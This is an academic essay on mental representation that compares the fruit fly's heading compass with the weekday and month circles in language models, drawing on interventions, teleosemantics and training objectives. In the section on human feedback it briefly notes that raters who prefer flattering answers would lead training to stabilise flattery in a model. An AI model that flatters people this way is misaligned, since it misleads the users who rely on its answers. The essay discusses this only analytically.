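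This is good evidence that the model is causally sensitive to the vehicle, but Williams's test concerns the relations among vehicles. A model that used each region of the circle as a label for looking up a stored answer would give the same results as one that moved a fixed distance round the circle. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B adds ordinary numbers, which suggests that it uses the regions as something like labels, since twelve points in any recognisable arrangement could be used to convert a month into a number. The order round the circle would then be a by-product of the text, even though the model uses the points.

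One finding suggests that the order of the days on the ring is meaningful. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday", the activations at layer 30 lay slightly towards Tuesday, and those for "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday. This would be unexpected if the days were seven unrelated labels. However, the researchers did not test whether the model uses these positions, and in the weekday task the model had already copied the day elsewhere long before layer 30.

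The evidence for success relevance is partial. Putting the state at the wrong day's point produces the wrong answer, so the state's position matters. But Engels and colleagues did not vary how closely the whole circle fits the calendar, or compare the calendar with a rival structure such as co-occurrence statistics, as Williams proposes.

### GPT-2's unused circle

GPT-2's days, months and years lie around circles as clearly as Mistral's do, but GPT-2 scores no better than chance on the calendar tasks. If the circular shape were enough for representation, GPT-2 would represent weekdays as well as Mistral does. On accounts that require a representation to be used, these tasks give no reason to say that GPT-2 represents weekdays.

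GPT-2 could fail at arithmetic because it can't add, or for many other reasons, and still use a circle to predict the next word in "Monday, Tuesday,". Likewise, whether the rats in Gibson and colleagues' experiment appeared to need their compass depended on where they started. An experimenter could choose something GPT-2 does well, such as continuing a list of days, and then move the point on the circle. If nothing changed in that task or others, the circle would look like a side effect of word counts.

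### Shapes across several models

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, asked whether other models arrange times and dates in similar ways. Most of their tests used Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and some used Llama models with up to 70 billion. A typical prompt describes three people who each took a bus on a different date and asks who took it first.

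Their method starts from a guess about the shape. If dates lie on a circle of radius 1, two dates separated by a fraction δ of the year, up to half a year, should be

2 sin(πδ)

apart, so 31 December and 1 January almost touch, and dates six months apart are at a distance of 2. The method then looks for a projection of the activations that best reproduces these distances and checks it on prompts that it hasn't used. Doing the same for lines, clusters and other shapes shows which guess fits best, though the scores are often close. The best shapes were similar across models, and they changed with the question.

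Tiblias and colleagues also found that adding noise to the directions that held a shape consistently impaired the models' reasoning, while the same amount of noise in random directions had a negligible effect. This shows causal sensitivity in more models and for more kinds of content, but only in its weaker form. Noise destroys information about both the date and the arrangement of the dates, so the experiment can't show which the model was using.

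They also found that models performed better where the shapes were cleaner. Success relevance would lead us to expect this, but it is a correlation, and better training might produce both cleaner shapes and better answers. It's also unclear why a cleaner circle would help the model answer who took a bus first that year, since the circle puts 31 December next to 1 January and the question requires the model to keep them as far apart as possible.

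### Whether an intervention can reveal content

All these experiments change a vehicle. A critic can therefore accept every result and say that they show only that the vehicle matters, not what it represents. Williams similarly warns that a structure to which processing is sensitive might still correspond to any number of things. Moving Mistral's state to the Thursday point shifts its answer towards Saturday whether the point stands for the day, for the word "Thursday" or for the fourth place in a cycle of seven. Rotating a fly's bump makes the fly turn back whether the bump stands for its heading or its angle to the sun.

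The critic is right about any single intervention, but a set of them can rule out more. The edits to Mistral's circle covered every step size from one day to seven, so the same Thursday point should favour Saturday when the prompt adds two days and Sunday when it adds three. A state that was only an instruction to produce a particular word could not do that. In the fly, a state that meant only "turn left" would not explain why the size of the turn matches the rotation, or why the turn brings the bump back.

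The question such experiments leave open is also open in brains. Green and colleagues could interpret the flies' turns as corrections of heading because others had already established what moves the bump in an intact fly. To interpret interventions on a model, we likewise need evidence about what puts its state at a given point.

Further interventions could also separate some of the rival contents in the model. An experimenter could move the state from Wednesday to Thursday, then ask how long it is until the weekend and what letter the day begins with. If the calendar answers changed and the spelling answers did not, the circle would stand for something about the day beyond the letters of its name. The experimenter would have to leave the rest of the vector unchanged, because averaging it out would also remove whatever the model uses for spelling. The rest of the vector would then still carry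 the original day, so the calendar answers would probably change less. Even a clear result would leave open whether the circle stands for the day itself or for patterns in how people write about it. Deciding between these would require Williams's comparison of rival structures.

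## Evolution and training as sources of function

When an experimenter rotates a fly's bump and the fly turns off course, we say that the fly is mistaken about its heading. The experiment alone doesn't justify the word "mistaken", since every neuron did what its inputs made it do. An error requires a standard that the bump failed to meet. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau treats such a standard as part of what a representation is. On his view, every representation has truth conditions, which separate the possible situations in which it is true from those in which it is false.

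Teleosemantic theories base the standard for proper functioning on a thing's history. Hearts exist today because pumping blood kept animals alive, so a heart that stops pumping is failing. Hearts also thud, but the thud never helped anything survive, so a silent heart that pumped well would not be failing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that proponents usually understand a thing's function as the effect for which natural selection, or some similar process, favoured it.

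### What an evolved function adds

The philosopher Ruth Millikan looks for the function in the mechanism that uses a state, which she calls the state's consumer. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea, 2013) illustrates this with the honeybee's dance. The pattern of a dance sends other bees to a particular place. In the past, such flights helped hives survive when there was nectar at that place. The dance therefore has two contents, an instruction to fly there and a description that nectar is there. If the nectar has gone, the description is false, even if the bees follow the instruction.

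The same reasoning works for the fly's compass, whose consumer is the steering circuit. Let H be the fly's true heading and G the direction it needs to go. In this fly, the bump for a heading sits k degrees further round the ring, so a correct bump is at H + k and the goal signal is at G + k. If the bump is at ψ, the circuit turns the fly by G + k − ψ, and its new heading is

H + G + k − ψ,

which equals G only if ψ = H + k. Steering by the bump got the fly's ancestors where they needed to go only when the bump matched their real heading, so on Millikan's account the bump says that the fly is facing that way. When an experimenter moves it, it becomes false.

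Karen Neander's account focuses on what produces a perceptual state. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes it, the state represents whatever feature it has the function of responding to. Toads, like frogs, have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, so for Neander the states represent such objects. A toad that snaps at a pellet has therefore perceived it correctly, even though the pellet doesn't nourish it. On a consumer-based account, the toad is wrong, as the frog was.

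On Neander's account too, heading is a good candidate for what the compass represents, and it seems a better one than the angle to a landmark. Landmarks move the bump, but signals about turning also move it in the dark, when no landmark is visible. Both kinds of input carry information about heading.

### A compass without a history

Histories other than evolution could also provide a standard. Williams lists three processes from Shea's later work that can stabilise a disposition, or keep it in place because of its results: natural selection, contribution to the persistence of a single organism, and learning from feedback. As an example of the second, a fly that steers well finds food and survives, and its steering circuit survives with it.

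Not all learning provides feedback of this kind. In Stentiford and colleagues' simulation, the learning rule that matched views to bump positions did not depend on whether the fly then steered well, so it doesn't make any position a success or a failure.

Donald Davidson explored how much depends on history by imagining that lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being, now known as Swampman. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use the case to ask whether the right internal organisation is enough for content. If only evolution can supply content, Swampman's brain states have none, although he behaves exactly like an ordinary person. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks he acquires it by interacting with his surroundings, learning from feedback and developing stable patterns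 of success and failure.

Suppose the lightning makes a fly instead. Its bump follows its heading, and it steers by the bump. If we silenced its compass neurons or rotated the bump, it would respond like any other fly, and we couldn't distinguish it from an ordinary fly by any recording. So by the removal test, the evidence that led neuroscientists to say the bump represents heading doesn't depend on the fly's evolutionary history.

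Defenders of the historical view can reply that evidence for a claim is different from what makes it true. A perfectly forged banknote passes every test in a shop, but its origin still makes it a forgery. They can also ask why it is a mistake when the swamp fly goes off course. If we answer that the fly missed the direction given by its own goal signal, we need a reason to call that signal a goal. History provides one, although the swamp fly's later life might too.

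A language model would be like Swampman if a random number generator happened to produce weights identical to a trained model's. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different because its weights come from weights that training shaped, much as an animal's genes come from its parents.

### Were heading rings selected for heading?

The best evidence that selection shaped the insect compass comes from comparing species. Pisokas and colleagues point out that the fruit fly and the locust still share the same basic circuit after 400 million years of separate evolution, and infer that the circuit is essential to the insect brain.

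The differences in how the circuits close the ring are more telling. The fly's doughnut-shaped structure joins the two ends, while the locust's crescent relies on fibres that cross the middle of the protocerebral bridge. In bumblebees, an extra neuron seems to close the ring, according to an unpublished observation by one of the researchers. Inheritance alone could have preserved the same anatomy for a long time, but here the anatomy changed and the ring stayed closed. We would expect this if animals with a break in the ring did worse, since the bump could not follow them through a full turn.

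Moths and butterflies complicate this argument. Their ellipsoid body is almost straight and their bridge is split down the middle, so they can't close the ring the way flies or locusts do. They either close it some other way or don't need a closed ring.

Pisokas and colleagues also suggest why the two circuits trade off speed and stability differently. In simulation, the fly's circuit settled on a new heading in about half the time the locust's took, but it slowed to the locust's pace when the researchers gave it the locust's pattern of inhibition. Fruit flies make rapid turns, whereas locusts migrate and have to hold a course for a long time. The researchers say that the locust's need for stability "might have provided the selective pressure" for a circuit that tolerates more noise.

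The caution is appropriate because an optimisation algorithm chose connection strengths that made each simulated circuit hold a bump. The simulations therefore show what the circuits could do, but not whether they do it in living insects. With only two species, it is also easy to find some difference in habits to match a difference in wiring. A better test would compare several migratory insects with close relatives that do not migrate.

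Even good evidence of selection wouldn't show that the ring evolved to track heading. Researchers infer that function mostly from what the ring does now. The experiments that silenced the fly's compass or moved its bump measured headings and turns, not how many offspring the flies left. This is a reasonable way to infer a function, much as we infer that wings evolved for flying. But it means that researchers didn't establish the ring's evolutionary function before concluding that it represents heading.

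Shea likewise suggests that philosophers start with scientific explanations that predict behaviour well and treat the contents those explanations mention as provisional evidence about what a theory of content should say. He also expects different kinds of system to need different theories, so a history that matters in one case need not matter in every case.

### Can training replace selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives functions to arrangements of weights in a language model, as natural selection gives functions to an animal's traits. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. Arrangements that reduce the loss are more likely to persist, just as traits that improve fitness are. On this account, an arrangement's function is its role in reducing the loss.

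The main difference they see between evolution and training is that mutations are random, while training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. They don't think this matters, because both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. Sheepdogs support their view, since herding is still what sheepdogs are for even though breeders deliberately choose which dogs mate.

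A more serious difference is that natural selection involves competition, in which a trait spreads because animals without it leave fewer descendants. Training usually adjusts one set of weights, so there may never have been a rival model without a weekday circle. We then need another explanation of what it means for training to keep a feature because of its effects.

Weight decay, a common feature of training, gives one explanation. In its simplest form, each step changes a weight w to

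w − η(∂L/∂w + λw),

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss rises as w increases, and η and λ are small positive numbers. The term λw pulls every weight towards zero. If a weight has no effect on the loss, nothing opposes this pull. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, only about 5% of such a weight is left after 100,000 steps. A weight can settle at a value other than zero only where

∂L/∂w = −λw,

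which means that shrinking it further would raise the loss. Training then keeps the weight because it helps, even though no rival lacked it. Real training is messier, and not every model has weight decay, but the example shows that selection among rivals isn't the only way for results to keep a structure in place.

### Probable text and appropriate answers

If training supplies the function, the kind of training determines what counts as an error. Williams argues that the two main stages of training set different standards. Pre-training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the next token of existing text, whether or not the text is true. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. If the people judge answers for honesty,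 truth helps explain which answers training reinforces.

Williams's example of Poland moving its capital to Kraków shows how far these standards can diverge. The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose that after the move, 95% of texts still say "Warsaw" and 5% say "Kraków". A model that gives the two names those probabilities has an average loss of

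−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.20.

A better-informed model that gives Kraków 95% and Warsaw 5% has an average loss of

−0.95 ln 0.05 − 0.05 ln 0.95 = 2.85.

More training on these texts would push the better-informed model towards the false answer.

By the standard of human feedback, "Warsaw" is now an error, because raters rewarded that answer when it was true. New raters would still reward it, though, because hardly anyone in the example has heard of the move. Feedback rewards only what raters believe, but their beliefs usually follow the facts, so the facts help explain what they reward. In the same way, food explains why frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, even though some of those things are pellets. This holds only where raters are reliable. If they consistently preferred flattering answers to true ones, training would stabilise flattery.

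In a similar case, an island moves to the other side of the International Date Line, skipping from a Thursday to a Saturday, and few people write about it. If we ask a model which day followed that Thursday on the island, the likely continuation is "Friday", but the true answer is "Saturday". Answering "Friday" is a success for a model trained only on text and a failure for a model trained to be honest.

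The model's internal state for Thursday is correct in both cases, because the error comes from applying the usual order of the days. The state itself can be wrong only if the model starts from the wrong day. Suppose two countries signed a treaty on a Tuesday, but a popular history book says Wednesday and most websites copy it. A model asked what day came after the signing might move its state to the Wednesday point and answer "Thursday". That state is wrong if the circle's function is to help give true answers about dates, but not if its function is to help predict text.

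The same circle could have both functions in turn. Shea describes an imaginary device that works with shapes on a screen. Given two shapes with a total area of 6 and three shapes with a total area of 4, it produces six shapes with a total area of 10. It multiplies the numbers of shapes and adds their areas. Whether it is a multiplier or an adder depends on its task, such as teaching children to multiply or estimating how much ink a pattern needs. Similarly, human feedback might give a model a new task while leaving its weekday circle unchanged. On an account based on stabilisation, the circle would gain a new function only if the new training helped keep it in place.

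Pre-training might also give a circle a function that involves the world. Williams points out that a model could work out the real capital to help predict what a badly informed person would write. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that a model may represent the world in order to predict the next word. They add that if a system could represent only what its training directly rewards, humans could represent only reproduction, since that is what evolution rewards, yet we can think about much else.

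### Contexts, uses and similar shapes

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Fintan Mallory applies Millikan's approach to word embeddings and holds that an embedding describes facts about the contexts in which a word appears. It is what Millikan calls a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, which both describes and directs, as the bee's dance does. On this view, the vector for "January" might describe the fact that the word often appears near "snow", and would be wrong if the word didn't. The weather itself would not be part of the content.

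Attention could also use the circle as a whole. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory agrees with structural accounts that something must exploit the relations between vehicles, and argues that attention can do this because it compares vectors by their dot product. On an ideal weekday circle of radius 1, the dot product is 0.62 for neighbouring days and −0.90 for days three steps apart, so an attention head could respond to how far apart two days are. Experiments would be needed to show whether any head does.

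*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature, and none of them concerns the state's history. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Mistral's weekday circle seems a good candidate. If the seven days are equally likely, a state that identifies the day carries log₂ 7 (about 2.8) bits of information, and Engels and colleagues showed that moving the state changes the answer.

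Yetman also rejects Shea's link between correct representation and success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time, but still has a map of Toronto. Similarly, a fly with reversed steering connections would always turn away from its goal, but its bump could still represent its heading. This seems right about the map, but it does not explain what makes a map itself wrong. Yetman is also neutral about whether language models represent the world or only text, so his conditions can support the claim that the circle is a representation without settling whether it represents days or their names.

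Landau and Keren argue that similar geometry can't determine content, because it doesn't distinguish a correct state from a mistaken one. They are responding to some researchers' view that large models develop increasingly similar activations because they are all converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models have more chances to match by accident. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the similarities disappeared, though some local ones remained.

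This matters for circles because Tiblias and colleagues found similar shapes in several models. The models may simply have learned the same patterns from similar texts. Landau and Keren recommend asking which tasks the activations serve and which later parts of the model use them.

### Is the circle only a by-product?

Someone could accept that training supplies functions and still argue that the circle of months is a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat. Counts of which words appear together are enough to arrange the months in a circle, so on this view nothing selected the circle for tracking months.

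In Karkada and colleagues' theory, leaving a pattern out of an embedding adds the square of its λ to the total squared error in reproducing the table of co-occurrences. Training keeps the circle of months because its λ is large, so dropping it would add a lot of error. It therefore isn't quite true that nothing selected the circle. But the circle helps to reproduce which words appear together, so the objection should be that training selected it for tracking text, which is close to Mallory's view of what embeddings describe.

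Defenders of the circle can reply that structures often acquire functions after they appear. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), teleosemantics explains what gives a state its content in a system that is already organised, not how that organisation arose. So a circle that came from word counts could still acquire the function of tracking months, provided later layers came to rely on it for that purpose and training kept it partly for that reason.

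The evidence so far supports only the claim that some models rely on their circles. Mistral's and Llama's later layers use them in calendar tasks, but GPT-2's performance gives no sign that it uses its own. These experiments examined finished models, which can use a feature that training would have kept anyway. Nanda and colleagues did follow a network through training, but its only task was modular addition, so its circles were not by-products of learning from text.

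Researchers could start by saving a language model at many points during training and measuring, at each one, how evenly the months are spaced around the circle and how much moving the month state changes the model's answers about dates. If the spacing became more even once later layers began to use the circle, that would suggest that use was shaping it. This evidence would not be conclusive, because more training might improve the circle and the answers independently.

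A stronger test would interfere with the training itself. Researchers could copy a partly trained model, block later layers in one copy from reading the month circle for date calculations, and continue training both on the same text. If the circle became distorted only in the blocked copy, its use in date calculations had been helping to maintain it. If both circles stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because words such as "ski" and "beach" might be enough to maintain the circle on their own, as Karkada and colleagues' experiment with the erased month counts suggests.

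Researchers could use weight decay to separate these influences without blocking anything. The loss is an average over all the tokens the model predicts, so the derivative ∂L/∂w is also an average of one contribution per token. Once a weight has settled, these contributions together balance the decay. Researchers could take the weights that write the month circle and compare the contributions from tokens that complete date calculations, such as "March" in "four months after November is March", with those from tokens such as "snow". If removing the date calculations would leave the weights noticeably smaller, the calculations are part of why the circle is there.

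Even then, the circle's function might be to help predict what people write about dates. To find out whether it also has the function of helping to get dates right, researchers would have to repeat the analysis for training on human feedback, using the reward instead of the loss. If rewards for correct dates helped to maintain the circle, a state that put the treaty on a Wednesday would be failing to perform that function, even if many websites gave the same day.
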